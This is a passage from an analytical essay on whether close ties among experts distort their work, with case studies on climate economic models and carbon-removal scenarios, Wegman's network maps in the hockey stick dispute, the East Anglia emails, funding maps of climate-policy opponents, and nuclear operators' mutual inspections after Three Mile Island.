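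Some states still refer to the social cost of carbon in their policies. New York uses a central discount rate of 2%, according to the Cost of Carbon Project. Pope (2026) reports in *What exactly is the "social cost" of carbon emissions?* that the Virginia governor's new energy plan mentions it.

Research has continued, and has mostly raised cost estimates. Technology Networks' *Accounting for Ocean Damage Nearly Doubles Economic Cost of Climate Change* describes a January 2026 study that added harm to fisheries, reefs and ports, raising one estimate from $51 to $97.20 a tonne. Fillon, Linsenmeier and Wagner, in *Climate shift uncertainty and economic damages* (2026), found that economists usually add the average yearly warming to every day of the year, although some seasons warm more than others. Correcting this increased the projected loss of growth by about 16%. A review by three scientific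 networks, summarised in Down To Earth's *Climate damage cost up to 4 times higher*, concluded that earlier work had substantially underestimated the social cost of carbon.

Regulators were already relying on one high estimate when other researchers found a fault in it. In 2024 three researchers at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research published a paper in *Nature* which found that the world was already committed to losing 19% of its income within 26 years. A network of central banks used their damage estimates in its scenarios for testing banks. In 2025 a group that included Solomon Hsiang, one of the founders of the Climate Impact Lab, showed that faulty figures for Uzbekistan had distorted the results. Leaving out that country cut the projected loss for 2100 under high emissions from 62% to 23%. *Nature* retracted the paper that December. Rivals could find the fault because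 the data and code were public.

### How carbon removal entered the scenarios

Carbon removal became a convention through the process models, whose main removal method is bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS). Plants take carbon dioxide from the air as they grow, and a power station burns them and captures the gas for burial underground.

Only six of the 177 scenarios in the IPCC's 2007 report were in the category closest to 2°C. The Fifth Assessment, in 2014, had 116 in the equivalent range. Sabine Fuss and colleagues found in *Betting on Negative Emissions* (2014) that 101 of those 116 needed global emissions to fall below zero after 2050. The Sixth Assessment, in 2022, placed 541 scenarios in the categories that limit warming to 2°C or less, and nearly all of them remove carbon dioxide. Most of those that aim for 2°C store 170 to 650 billion tonnes by 2100 through bioenergy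 with carbon capture and storage (BECCS), or 4 to 17 years of current fossil emissions.

Some of the models' reliance on carbon removal was unavoidable. Each year of rising emissions used up more of what the world could emit before passing 2°C, which made it harder for any model to meet the target by cuts alone. But several assumptions that most teams shared added a lot to that reliance. Modellers usually set the limit for 2100 and allowed the world to exceed it on the way. They assumed that bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) would work on a huge scale at a reasonable price, and they used a discount rate of around 5% to find the cheapest path.

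Suppose that cutting a tonne of emissions costs $50 in 2020 and removing a tonne in 2080 will cost $200. At a discount rate of 5%, the 2080 cost is worth only about $11 in 2020, so the model postpones the work. At 2% it is worth $61, and the model makes the cut at once. In a 2019 modelling study, Johannes Emmerling and colleagues found that lowering the rate from 5% to 2% raised the starting carbon price from $21 to $55 a tonne and reduced the net removal needed over the century by about 300 billion tonnes. Discounting therefore influenced both conventions, by making distant damage look small in the cost-benefit models and distant removal look cheap in the process models.

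The idea of relying on bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) gained official standing when modellers chose inputs for climate scientists. Before the IPCC's Fifth Assessment, they had to pick a low-emissions path that climate models around the world would use. The Dutch IMAGE team offered one that relied on BECCS, though some people doubted that it was feasible. In 2009, a panel of modellers and close colleagues checked whether other models could reproduce the path, and approved it when they could. The test did not show whether farmers and engineers could carry it out.

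Governments then based policy on the result. The Paris Agreement of 2015 calls for a balance between emissions and removals in the second half of the century. In 2020, Britain's official climate advisers planned for engineered removal of about 58 million tonnes a year by 2050. In 2024, the *State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* report estimated that engineered methods worldwide, excluding forests and soils, were removing about 1.3 million tonnes a year.

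Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters, two climate researchers, called relying on carbon removal "an unjust and high-stakes gamble" in *The Trouble with Negative Emissions* (2016). If the technology fails, the harm will fall on people other than those who postponed emissions cuts. Carbon Brief's *DeBriefed 23 October 2026* (2026) reports that a temporary breach of 1.5°C is now "inevitable". Bringing the temperature back down within this century would require large net removals, whatever the merits of the models that first assumed them.

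### Who writes the scenarios?

The people who assess mitigation research for the IPCC are often the people who produced it. The IPCC's 2014 mitigation volume had 235 lead authors. *Patterns of Authorship in the IPCC Working Group III Report* (2016), by Esteve Corbera and colleagues, traces where the volume's authors had trained and worked, and maps who had written papers together. American and British universities dominated the training, including that of many authors from poorer countries. A small group wrote together often. Economists, engineers and natural scientists were central, while scholars from the humanities hardly took part. Corbera and colleagues took this as a sign that an epistemic community was influencing how the IPCC defined mitigation.

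A few prolific people dominate joint papers in most sciences, so the map alone does not show anything unusual. It is more informative about diversity, because inviting authors from more countries may add few new views if they all trained at the same places. Hannah Hughes and Matthew Paterson, who had worked on that study, went further in *Narrowing the Climate Field* (2017), arguing that the best-connected authors had gained the power to decide what counts as research on mitigation. But data on careers and affiliations cannot show whether other authors would have written the text differently.

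In *Organising Policy-Relevant Knowledge for Climate Action*, Cointe, Cassen and Nadaï studied how the modellers work by reading project documents, attending conferences and interviewing 15 modellers and experts from seven institutions. One of the three had belonged to a French modelling team since 2008, which gave them good access but also makes the study partly an insider's account.

The field organised itself to serve the IPCC. In 2006 the IPCC decided to stop commissioning scenarios and leave them to researchers. Modellers had lobbied for this, and one recalled that the IPCC's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, worried that they had no funding. A few modellers "got together overnight" and announced the Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium, which they formally created in 2007. The consortium's members overlapped with the lead authors of the IPCC's 2014 volume, especially in the chapter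 on ways of reaching climate targets.

The chapter drew on a database of 1,184 scenarios from 30 models, but 11 of those models supplied 966 of the scenarios. About 95% came from projects in which teams ran the same set of cases on different models, and two of these projects supplied 740, or 62%. The 101 scenarios with net removal were therefore not 101 separate judgements, because each project gave its teams common instructions, much as the volunteers in the guessing experiment shared the same early guesses. The European Union paid for several of the largest projects because it wanted to know how to meet its 2°C goal.

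Cointe and colleagues' interviews with modellers support the worry about insularity. One modeller described a degree of "group thinking". Others said that standard projects left little time to improve what was distinctive in each model. Taking part in them was "a matter of pedigree", a sign that other teams recognised your model. Yet the underlying models differ a good deal. The IMAGE team prefers to count cows and tonnes of cereal, while the German model ReMIND started as a study of how economies innovate.

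Modellers have also helped to write the field's history. *Anticipating futures through models* (van Beek, Hajer and colleagues, 2020) traces how these models became so prominent from 1970 onwards. Detlef van Vuuren, who leads the IMAGE team, and Cassen, who also worked on the interview study, co-wrote it. Insiders know things that outsiders would miss, but this history and the interview study are not independent of each other.

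### The modellers' reply

Modellers say that critics mistake conditional statements for forecasts. A scenario describes the cheapest way to meet a target if certain technologies and policies are available. Modellers blame misuse on readers who download the scenario database and treat it as a statistical sample without reading the study behind each run.

The modelers can also point to results that went against their own convention. For the Fifth Assessment, teams reran their 2°C cases without carbon capture. The median cost rose by 138%, but that figure came from only four models, because the others could not meet the target or their teams did not report a cost. The IPCC printed this in its summary for governments. Running the same case on many models also shows which results depend on one team's choices. Several of the big models now have open code, and anyone can download the scenarios.

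This answers the charge of secrecy well, but the charge of a shared blind spot less well. Comparing models can only reveal assumptions on which they differ, and for years nearly all of them used a similar discount rate. The modellers Massimo Tavoni and Richard Tol raised another problem in *Counting Only the Hits?* (2010). A run that fails to meet a strict target produces no scenario, so the database holds only the successes, and models with optimistic assumptions are over-represented in it. Policymakers could see that 101 of 116 scenarios used carbon removal, but not how many runs without it had failed or had never been tried.

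Outsiders have found assumptions that the model comparisons did not test. Tejal Kanitkar and colleagues in India examined 556 scenarios from the Sixth Assessment and reported in 2024 that, in all of them, income per person in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia was still below the world average in 2050. The cheapest path for the world largely preserved today's inequality, and the modelling teams, based mainly in rich countries, had not treated that as a fault.

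Some of the strongest recent criticism comes from insiders. In 2025 Matthew Gidden, Joeri Rogelj and colleagues, several of whom have worked on the scenarios, estimated in *Nature* that the world could safely bury about 1,460 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, roughly a tenth of earlier industry estimates. They ruled out places with earthquakes, people nearby or other hazards. Filling all of that storage with carbon dioxide removed from the air would lower the global temperature by at most 0.7°C. That leaves much less room to exceed a temperature target and later return to it than many scenarios had assumed.

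### Closeness or demand?

Officials adopted a single price for carbon because an agency comparing the costs and benefits of a rule needs one figure to multiply by the tonnes of emissions. The modellers' estimates differed by a factor of five, and officials, under pressure from a court, averaged them. When EPA replaced all three models in 2023, it again averaged three estimates and presented one central figure. Even the 3% discount rate owed more to White House guidance than to agreement among economists. Officials relied on weak damage functions, by contrast, because very few people were building them and there was nobody else to ask, so the small size of the field did more harm here than friendship or loyalty did.

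The models came to rely on carbon removal partly because of what governments wanted and partly because of the modellers' own choices. Governments chose the 2°C target, paid for studies of how to reach it and kept emitting, which would have pushed any group of modellers towards removal. That demand does not explain why so many teams let the world overshoot the target until 2100, or why they used a 5% discount rate when Emmerling's group could show that a 2% rate changed the results so much. Those choices spread through joint projects, and the people who made them then assessed the results for the IPCC.

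Events after 2015 give a rough test of whether close ties among modellers kept them from exploring paths with little carbon removal. At the Paris conference, governments asked the IPCC for a special report on 1.5°C, and by then many researchers were criticising the dependence on BECCS. In 2018 Arnulf Grubler and colleagues published a scenario that reached 1.5°C without BECCS by assuming that better buildings, vehicles and appliances would cut the world's energy use by about 40% by 2050. Grubler worked at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, which had hosted the scenario databases and trained many of the field's leaders. Close ties had therefore not made it impossible for modellers to explore such a path, though few had tried until people outside the field objected.

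## What did maps of climate scientists' networks, and of their opponents', show?

Researchers mapped the networks among the IPCC's mitigation authors to find out whose ideas were missing. Ten years earlier, three statisticians had given a US House committee a similar map as a reason to distrust one of climate science's best-known findings. Sociologists have since mapped the climate countermovement, the organisations and funders that campaign against climate science or climate policy.

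### The hockey stick

In 1998 and 1999 Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes published estimates of past temperatures in the Northern Hemisphere, eventually going back to the year 1000. Thermometers have covered enough of the world for only about 150 years, so the three relied on proxies, which are natural records that vary with temperature, such as tree rings, corals and ice cores. Their graph sloped gently down for nine centuries and rose sharply in the twentieth, like a hockey stick. They concluded that the 1990s had been the warmest decade of the millennium, and the IPCC featured the graph in its 2001 report.

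Two Canadians from outside the field, the mining consultant Stephen McIntyre and the economist Ross McKitrick, attacked the statistics. In 2005 Joe Barton, the Republican chairman of the House energy committee, wrote to the three scientists demanding their data, their computer code and a list of everyone who had ever funded them. His staff also asked the statistician Edward Wegman for advice, and he recruited two colleagues, Scott and Said. Their July 2006 report, *Ad Hoc Committee Report on the 'Hockey Stick' Global Climate Reconstruction*, criticized the method and made a claim about the people who used it, with very different evidence for each.

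### What the statisticians got right

Mann's team condensed dozens of North American tree-ring series with principal component analysis, which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation in a set of data. Analysts normally measure each series' variation from its own long-run average. Mann's team measured it from the average for 1902 to 1980, when they had thermometer readings to compare. If a series rose in those years, its values in all the earlier centuries were far from that average, so it seemed to vary enormously.

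Suppose two series each run for 580 years. One stays at 0 for 500 years and at 1 for the last 80, forming a crude hockey stick. The other swings between +0.5 and −0.5 throughout. Their variance, the average squared distance from a reference point, depends on the point the analyst chooses.

| Series | Measured from the 580-year average | Measured from the average of the last 80 years |
|---|---|---|
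| Flat, then a late jump | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Steady swings | 0.25 | 0.25 |

On the same data, the usual method yields mainly the steady swings, while Mann's yields mainly the hockey stick. Wegman's team also ran Mann's procedure 10,000 times on random series with no trend, and it strongly tended to produce hockey sticks.

The team ran this test with McIntyre's program and his help, so it was not a very independent check on him. A blogger who writes as Deep Climate later found that the program had drawn the dozen examples printed in the report from the 100 most hockey-stick-shaped results. The examples therefore exaggerated the bias in Mann's method, although the bias was real.

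Wahl and Ammann (2006) tested whether the bias mattered to the final graph by rerunning the reconstruction with and without the disputed step. The temperatures were nearly the same, apart from a slight warming of the early fifteenth century. With correct centring, the hockey stick drops from the first pattern in the North American data to the fourth, so it survives if the analyst keeps four or more patterns. McIntyre and McKitrick argued for keeping fewer. Wegman's team replied that the two critics had only pointed out a faulty method and had never offered a reconstruction of their own.

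### Mann and his 42 co-authors

The claim about people rested on a map of who had written papers with whom. Wegman's team argued as follows:

1. They searched a database of publications, found 42 people who had written papers with Mann, and recorded which of them had also written with one another.
2. A computer program sorted the 43 people into nine groups with many ties inside and few outside. Mann, Bradley, Hughes, Phil Jones, Keith Briffa, Tim Osborn and Scott Rutherford had all written with one another.
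3. A second map covered the 75 people who had published most often on past temperatures.
4. A chart of twelve leading reconstructions showed that many had used the same proxies.
5. Editors often choose referees from the papers that an author cites. In a small, close-knit field, the team reasoned, they would probably choose the author's friends, who might miss errors or repeat them.

The first map included only people who had written with Mann, so he was bound to have a tie to all 42 of the others, and nobody on it could be more than two steps from anybody else. Wegman's team said it had focused on Mann partly because he was very influential, "as can be seen by his high degree of centrality". But that centrality came from the team's decision to start with him. The team had found that Mann's choice of reference point produced the shape of his graph, and its own choice of starting point shaped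 its map in much the same way. A map of AI safety drawn from one donor's grants has the same flaw.

The map of 75 authors was fairer, because people did not need a tie to Mann to be on it. Mann was still well connected, but so were Briffa, Edward Cook and Simon Tett, and Tett had never written with Mann. One group of five had no ties to anyone outside the group. Wegman's team did not map any other field, so readers could not tell whether this pattern was unusual.

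The team also did not know who had refereed the hockey stick papers, since journals keep that confidential. Mann finished his doctorate in 1998, the year the first paper came out, and made many of the ties on the map later, so those ties cannot have influenced that paper's referees.

Two of the team's other points were better. One was that reconstructions that use the same tree rings can share the same faults, even if their authors have never met. The other was that climate historians relied heavily on statistics but seemed to have little contact with statisticians. A map of ties inside the field cannot support this charge of insularity, because it doesn't show whether people in the field have ties to those outside it.

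The press concentrated on the map. *Hockey Stick Hokum*, a Wall Street Journal editorial, concluded that climate research often resembled "a mutual-admiration society". In RealClimate's *The missing piece at the Wegman hearing* (2006), a group of climate scientists joked that the accusation had at least brought their blog some public recognition.

### What survived of the graph

Sherwood Boehlert, the Republican chairman of the House science committee, had asked the National Research Council (NRC), part of the US National Academies, to examine the same dispute. Its twelve-member committee included statisticians and the sceptical satellite researcher John Christy. National Academies' *'High Confidence' That Planet Is Warmest in 400 Years* (2006) summarises the committee's findings, which became less certain the further back they went:

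| Claim about the last few decades of the twentieth century | The committee's view |
|---|---|
| Warmer than any comparable period in 400 years | High confidence |
| Warmer than any comparable period since 900 | Less confidence, though many places were warmer than in any other 25 years |
| Warmer than the centuries before 900 | Very little confidence in any global average |
| The 1990s and 1998 were the warmest decade and year in 1,000 years | Even less confidence than in the thousand-year claim for the whole period |

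The committee called Mann's main conclusion "plausible". It advised against his way of centring the data, but judged that this had little effect on the result. The National Research Council's *Surface Temperature Reconstructions for the Last 2,000 Years* (2006) explained that fewer than 30 proxy series with yearly readings reached back to the year 1000. The committee also wanted researchers to make their data easier to obtain. Gerald North, its chair, told the House hearing that he did not dispute Wegman's criticism of the method, but that this did not make Mann's conclusion false. In *Statement by Science Committee Chairman Sherwood Boehlert* (2006), Boehlert said that the report showed the value of asking scientists for guidance.

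By Wegman's standard, this committee was not fully independent either. His bibliography lists a 1999 paper that one member, Franco Biondi, wrote with Hughes. The supporting studies have a similar problem. RealClimate (2006) quoted the NRC committee's list of six papers that backed Mann's conclusion, and people who had written with Mann produced five of them, including Wahl and Ammann's. The sixth was a temperature reconstruction by Anders Moberg and colleagues in Sweden, Norway and Russia. They used lake and ocean sediments for slow changes in temperature and tree rings for fast ones, and found much larger swings than Mann had. In their reconstruction, the years around 1000 to 1100 were as warm as most of the twentieth century, but not as warm as the years after 1990.

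Mann's group followed the NRC's suggestions and reconstructed past temperatures again with more data in *Proxy-based reconstructions of hemispheric and global surface temperature variations* (Mann, Zhang and colleagues, 2008). In 2011, Blakeley McShane and Abraham Wyner, two statisticians from outside climate science, analysed the data that Mann's group had used. They found that the proxies predicted temperature no better than random series did, and that earlier researchers had understated their uncertainty. Using their own model, they still estimated an 80% chance that 1997–2006 was the warmest decade in a thousand years, but only a 36% chance that 1998 was the warmest year. Several climate scientists and statisticians published replies disputing their choice of data and methods.

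In 2013, the PAGES 2k Consortium, a group of 78 researchers from 24 countries, combined 511 proxy series and concluded that the world had been warmer in 1971–2000 than at any time in nearly 1,400 years. A map of coauthorship in the field would by then have looked more close-knit than Wegman's, because so many researchers had signed one paper. But the evidence was stronger, since the consortium had far more data and made that data public.

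### The retraction

In 2008 Said, Wegman and two others published their ideas about networks in "Social networks of author–coauthor relationships", an article in the journal *Computational Statistics & Data Analysis*. They suggested that some styles of collaboration were more likely than others to lead to lenient peer review. According to *Retraction notice to "Social networks of author-coauthor relationships"* (2011), the editors retracted the article because its opening page and a half contained passages from Wikipedia and two textbooks without sufficient attribution.

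The retraction was for copying, so it does not prove that the argument about networks was wrong. The episode is still awkward for that argument, because emails later made public showed that the journal's editor had reviewed the article himself and accepted it within a week. Kathleen Carley, a network analysis specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told *USA Today* that she would have asked for major revisions. A later text quoted on DeSmog, a website that campaigns against climate denial, still called the link between co-authorship styles and weak reviewing a conjecture.

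Wegman's report to Congress drew wider accusations from John Mashey, a retired computer scientist. Mashey (2010), in *Strange Scholarship in the Wegman Report*, counted 35 of its 91 pages as mostly plagiarised and complained that one of Barton's staff had supplied much of the source material. George Mason University, Wegman's employer, reprimanded him over the article in 2012 but found no misconduct in the report.

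### The stolen emails

In November 2009 a hacker released more than 1,000 emails from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia in England. Jones, Briffa and Osborn, three of the seven people in Wegman's tightest group, worked there, so the public could now read what they had written to Mann and to one another.

Some of the emails were about keeping rivals' work out of journals and IPCC reports. In 2004 Jones told Mann that he and a colleague would keep two papers out of the next IPCC report, "even if we have to redefine what the peer-review literature is". The report cited both papers. In another message that year Jones said he "went to town" in reviews of two papers that criticised his unit's work on Siberia. The danger here was that a scientist would review his critics too harshly, which is a different problem from Wegman's worry that friends would go easy on one another.

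A dispute over the journal *Climate Research* is harder to judge. In 2003 it published a paper by Willie Soon and Sallie Baliunas, who argued that the twentieth century had not been unusually warm. Mann suggested in an email that colleagues stop submitting papers to the journal, which sounds like a boycott to silence opponents. But Hans von Storch, the journal's new chief editor, resigned over its handling of the paper, as did several other editors. He was no ally of Mann, and the next year he published a well-known criticism of the hockey stick.

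The emails also showed disagreement inside the group. Briffa was one of Mann's closest collaborators, but in 1999, while the IPCC's authors were drafting the 2001 report, he complained of pressure to present a "nice tidy story" and wrote that "the recent warmth was probably matched about 1000 years ago". Readers could not have learned of his view from the published graph.

The worst evidence concerned openness. In May 2008 Jones asked Mann to delete any emails he had exchanged with Briffa about the IPCC's 2007 report, and to pass the request on to Wahl. Briffa had gone outside the IPCC's published review to consult Wahl about the report's text on the hockey stick. Wahl later told American investigators that he had deleted his emails. Jones had already resisted requests for data from McIntyre and others. In one week in July 2009 the unit received about 60 freedom of information requests. Some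 looked like harassment, but by then the researchers had been refusing reasonable requests for years.

Three British inquiries reported in 2010.

| Inquiry | What it cleared | What it criticised |
|---|---|---|
| House of Commons science committee | Jones's scientific reputation | A culture of withholding information, for which it mainly blamed the university |
| Lord Oxburgh's panel, which read eleven of the unit's publications | No deliberate scientific malpractice | Too little work with professional statisticians |
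| Sir Muir Russell's review of the emails | The scientists' rigour and honesty, and their conduct towards the IPCC | A consistent failure to be open, and a graph for a 1999 report that was misleading |

Muir Russell was referring to the graph behind the most quoted email, in which Jones mentioned a "trick" to "hide the decline". The decline was in tree-ring density, which stopped following thermometer readings after about 1960. Jones had replaced the later tree-ring data with thermometer data without saying so on the graph. Readers need to know if a proxy fails in a period when it can be checked against thermometers, because it may also have failed in the Middle Ages.

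Oxburgh's panel made a criticism close to Wegman's complaint that the researchers worked too little with statisticians, but it doubted that better methods would have changed the results much. The researchers had learned their methods from one another and, as often happens in such groups, missed a flaw that two outsiders found.

Andrew Montford, writing for the Global Warming Policy Foundation, a British group that opposes most climate policy, objected that Oxburgh's panel had not chosen its reading independently and that Muir Russell had not pressed Jones hard enough about deleted emails. One of Muir Russell's team had also spent many years at East Anglia. These are fair points about how the university set up the inquiries. In the most convincing part of Muir Russell's work, which did not depend on anyone's impartiality, his team downloaded public weather-station data, wrote their own program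 in under two days, and got a temperature record close to that of Jones's unit.

### Who pays the opponents?

The sociologist Robert Brulle published the best-known map of the countermovement's funding in *Institutionalizing Delay* (2014). He took organisations that earlier researchers had identified as opponents of climate action and combined their tax returns with a database of foundation grants. This gave him figures from 2003 to 2010 for 140 foundations and 91 think tanks, advocacy groups and trade associations.

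Together the 91 groups had an income of just over $900 million a year. Brulle could trace an average of $64 million a year, about 7%, to foundations, most of them conservative. Foundations linked to the oil company ExxonMobil and to Charles Koch and his brother David made few traceable grants to these groups after 2007, while the share of foundation money from DonorsTrust, a fund that lets donors give anonymously, rose to about a quarter. The timing suggests that some donors had become more secretive, but the tax records cannot show whose money DonorsTrust was passing on.

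Brulle's figure of $900 million a year was the total income of the opposing groups, and he noted that many of them also worked on taxes, health care or foreign policy. The American Enterprise Institute, one of the largest recipients, employed economists who favoured a carbon tax. Newspapers misreported the figure as the amount opponents spent on fighting climate action.

Brulle also looked at only one side. The communication scholar Matthew Nisbet had compared both in a 2011 report, *Climate Shift*, and estimated that in 2009 environmental groups spent $394 million on climate and energy, against $259 million for conservative groups and industry associations. Both figures are uncertain because dividing a large organisation's budget by subject takes a good deal of guesswork. Brulle had been one of Nisbet's reviewers but withdrew because he disagreed with the analysis. Brulle, Hall and colleagues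 returned to foundation funding of the countermovement in *Obstructing action* (2021).

### Who shares members and phrases?

In *Network structure and influence of the climate change counter-movement* (2015), Justin Farrell, a sociologist at Yale, listed 164 organisations that had promoted doubts about climate change and 4,556 people connected with them, including board members. He linked two organisations if they had a person in common, then used tax records to see which organisations had received money from ExxonMobil or the Koch family's foundations between 1993 and 2013.

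The organisations with this funding were more central, meaning that more of the shortest paths between other groups ran through them. Neither the amount of money nor an organisation's total assets made a difference. Farrell concluded that a tie to these donors signalled entry to an inner circle. Alternatively, the donors may have preferred groups that were already well connected, and the data cannot show which explanation is right. Shared people also inflate the map's density, much as joint papers do in a map of co-authors, because one person connected with ten groups creates 45 links between them.

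Farrell went further than others who mapped these networks by testing whether organisations' ties were related to the content of their texts. He collected 40,785 texts from the organisations and measured how closely their vocabulary matched that of three newspapers, presidents and members of Congress, on a scale from 0 to 1. Over time, the organisations' language grew more similar to that of the newspapers and presidents, but not to that of Congress. Groups with ExxonMobil or Koch money were closer to the newspapers' language by about 0.03, judging by the size of the other figures. Being an advocacy group made more than twice as much difference.

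This is weak evidence of influence, because the method compares the words in two texts and ignores what the texts claim. For example, "Carbon dioxide causes dangerous warming" and "Carbon dioxide does not cause dangerous warming" would get the maximum similarity score of 1. Farrell removed common words, which on standard lists include "does" and "not", and reduced the rest to their stems, which leaves the same five words in both sentences. An article that refuted a think tank's report point by point could therefore look very similar to the report. A rise in similarity also does not show who copied whom.

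Farrell (2015), in *Corporate funding and ideological polarization about climate change*, compared the themes of the texts and found that groups with corporate funding came to write more about natural climate cycles and the benefits of carbon dioxide than groups without it. This comparison is more informative because the unfunded groups show what opponents wrote without that funding. Donors may still have chosen groups whose views they liked. Some readers overstated the result, as they had with Wegman's. The blog post *Scientific Consensus and Corporate Influence* (2015) reported that the unfunded groups had no network of this kind, but Farrell's map shows them at the edges of the same network.

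In *Networks of Climate Obstruction* (2025), Alaina Kinol and colleagues examined Twitter posts by nine companies and trade associations in the oil, plastics and agricultural chemical industries. They found that the three industries mentioned one another and shared arguments against regulation. But companies mention their suppliers, customers and regulators for many reasons, so a similar count for banks or carmakers would help show how unusual these mentions were.

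### Four tests for a network map

Wegman's map will persuade people who dislike climate scientists, and Farrell's those who dislike oil companies, but the same four questions apply to both maps.

| Test | Wegman's maps | Brulle's funding map | Farrell's map |
|---|---|---|---|
| How did the researcher decide whom to include? | By ties to Mann in one map, and by number of papers in the other | By earlier researchers' lists of opponents | By published doubts about climate change, plus anyone connected with those groups |
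| Is there a comparison group? | No | No | Yes, groups without ExxonMobil or Koch money |
| Did ties go with content? | Not tested | Not tested | Funding did, slightly, but centrality did not |
| Have unconnected people checked the claim? | The statistics, yes, but not the claim about reviewers | Anyone can look up the tax records | Partly, since funding records are public |

The map of Mann's co-authors fails the first test completely, because people were included for their ties to him. Farrell's method was much better in that he chose organisations for what they had published, but he then added people who may never have said anything about the climate. His 4,556 people would include, for example, a think tank board member who joined because of its work on schools.

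Wegman could have tried the third test with evidence he already had. He named two reconstructions that he read as showing the Middle Ages were as warm as the present. Cook, an author of one of them, was also one of Mann's 42 co-authors. This and Briffa's email suggest that people could write papers with Mann without having to agree with him.

Farrell wrote that influence came more from network power than from wealth, but his own results support this less than he implied. When he tried to predict which groups' language was closest to that of the newspapers, a group's centrality in the network had almost no effect in any version of the calculation. The factors that mattered were whether a group had the funding, what type of organisation it was and the year.

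The fourth test is also a problem for researchers who study the countermovement, because their own field is small and specialized. In his paper, Farrell thanked Brulle and Riley Dunlap, another leading scholar in the field. More than 100 researchers contributed to *Climate Obstruction: A Global Assessment* (2025), many of them through a single research network based at Brown University, where Brulle has also worked. By Wegman's reasoning, their studies would not be independent. It is better to ask whether someone outside the circle could find a mistake, and they could, because the tax records are public.

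The same argument applies to climate sceptics. In 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, picked five people to write a report that played down the harm from greenhouse gases. They included McKitrick and the two satellite researchers, Christy and Roy Spencer. More than 85 scientists answered with a review of over 400 pages. Most of it dealt with the report's claims about the climate, which anyone can check without knowing how the five are connected.

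A tie can sometimes help investigators decide where to look. Soon, whose 2003 paper caused the trouble at *Climate Research*, disclosed in it that the American Petroleum Institute had provided some of the funding. In 2015, documents obtained by Greenpeace showed that he had since accepted more than $1.2 million from fossil fuel interests, had not disclosed it in at least eleven papers, and had described papers to his funders as "deliverables". Soon replied that money had never influenced his findings. The contracts do not settle whether his science was wrong, but they show what he had promised his sponsors, which a map of his ties could not.

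## Did close ties among American reactor operators improve safety?

American nuclear power offers a better test of how close ties affect people's work than the maps of climate scientists' ties, which could not show whether the ties made anyone's work better or worse. The companies that ran American reactors had little to do with one another until 1979, when an accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania frightened them into inspecting one another's plants and sharing news of their mistakes. Records show how the plants performed before and after this change.

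### A warning that nobody passed on

Three Mile Island and Davis-Besse, a plant near Toledo, Ohio, both had Babcock & Wilcox reactors, which Devanney calls "nearly identical" in *A Little Background*. In this design, water under high pressure carries heat from the core to steam generators, where a separate supply of water, the feedwater, boils into steam that drives a turbine. A tank called the pressuriser keeps the pressure steady, and a relief valve on top opens if the pressure climbs too high.

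On 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse reactor lost its feedwater. The relief valve opened, as it should, but stuck open, and the reactor's cooling water began to escape. Operators judged how much water the reactor held by the level in the pressuriser. The leak was at the top of that tank, so water rose towards it and the gauge showed a rising level while the reactor was losing water. The operators therefore stopped the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. After about 20 minutes they realised the valve was open and closed a second one behind it. The reactor had been running at only 9% of full power, according to Kadak, in *Operational Reactor Safety*, and the core suffered no damage.

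On 28 March 1979 the same thing happened at Three Mile Island's second reactor, which was running at 97% power. A core keeps producing heat after shutdown, roughly in proportion to its earlier power, so this one produced about eleven times as much. The valve stayed open for more than two hours, the operators cut back the emergency water because the gauge read high, and about half the core melted. Nobody died, and little radiation escaped.

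The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island blamed deficient training, among other things, for turning "what should have been a minor incident" into a serious accident. The plant's operators had nonetheless scored above the national average in their licensing exams, according to BTW Media. Derivan (2014), who was the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse in 1977, defends them in *TMI operators did what they were trained to do*. Training had taught the crews at both plants to worry about overfilling the pressuriser.

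In February 1978, 13 months before the accident, Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, urged the company to tell operators at all its plants not to stop the emergency pumps too early. Colleagues raised questions about the advice that nobody resolved, and the company never sent the instruction. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, had investigated Davis-Besse but did not warn other plants about the operators' mistake either.

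Operators need such warnings because dangerous faults are rare at any one plant. Suppose a certain failure happens once in every 50 years of running a reactor. A company with one reactor may never see it, but among a hundred reactors it will happen about twice a year. A company that hears only about its own plant can't learn of the failure until it happens there.

### Why one accident threatened everyone

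Within about two months of the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC had the other Babcock & Wilcox reactors shut down for changes, including those of companies that had done nothing wrong. It also stopped licensing new reactors for most of a year. Every operator could see that a second accident might close all the country's reactors.

Suppose that 25 companies run reactors, and each has a 1% chance each year of an accident so bad that the government closes every plant. Each company's yearly chance of losing its plants is then about 22%, and its own reactors account for only about one percentage point of that. Halving its own risk would hardly change the total, but if all 25 companies halved theirs, the total would fall to about 12%. Each company therefore has good reason to spend money on making its rivals safer.

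Joseph Rees, a scholar of regulation, named his book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) after this predicament. He conducted well over a hundred interviews for it, and officials told him that before the accident at Three Mile Island each company had behaved like an "island unto itself". He credits the industry's change to what he calls communitarian regulation, in which companies hold one another to shared standards. His interviews are good evidence of how much pressure executives felt, but weaker evidence that the pressure made reactors safer, because people in the industry had reason to praise a system they had built.

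The Price-Anderson Act, a federal law, also made operators share the cost of harm to the public. Since 1975, if claims after an accident exceeded the first layer of insurance, every reactor's owner had to contribute, initially up to $5 million per reactor. Devanney, who campaigns for nuclear power, calls this a "suicide pact" and says it drove the industry to act. But the first layer covered the claims after Three Mile Island, which came to about $71 million, so the other companies owed nothing, and the threat to their licences probably worried them more.

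### How operators inspect one another

The President's Commission told the industry to set and police its own standards, in addition to stricter regulation. In December 1979 the companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit in Atlanta whose board was mainly their chief executives. Its first president, Eugene Wilkinson, had commanded the world's first nuclear submarine, and many of the early staff also came from the Navy.

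The commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered INPO as a model for oil companies. Its chapter *Changing Business as Usual* (2011) describes how INPO inspected 66 sites, with 104 reactors, visiting each site every two years. A team had about 20 members. About a third were permanent staff, another third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and one or two more writing up and reviewing their findings. They watched crews handle simulated emergencies and avoided checklists, which might have encouraged managers to tick boxes.

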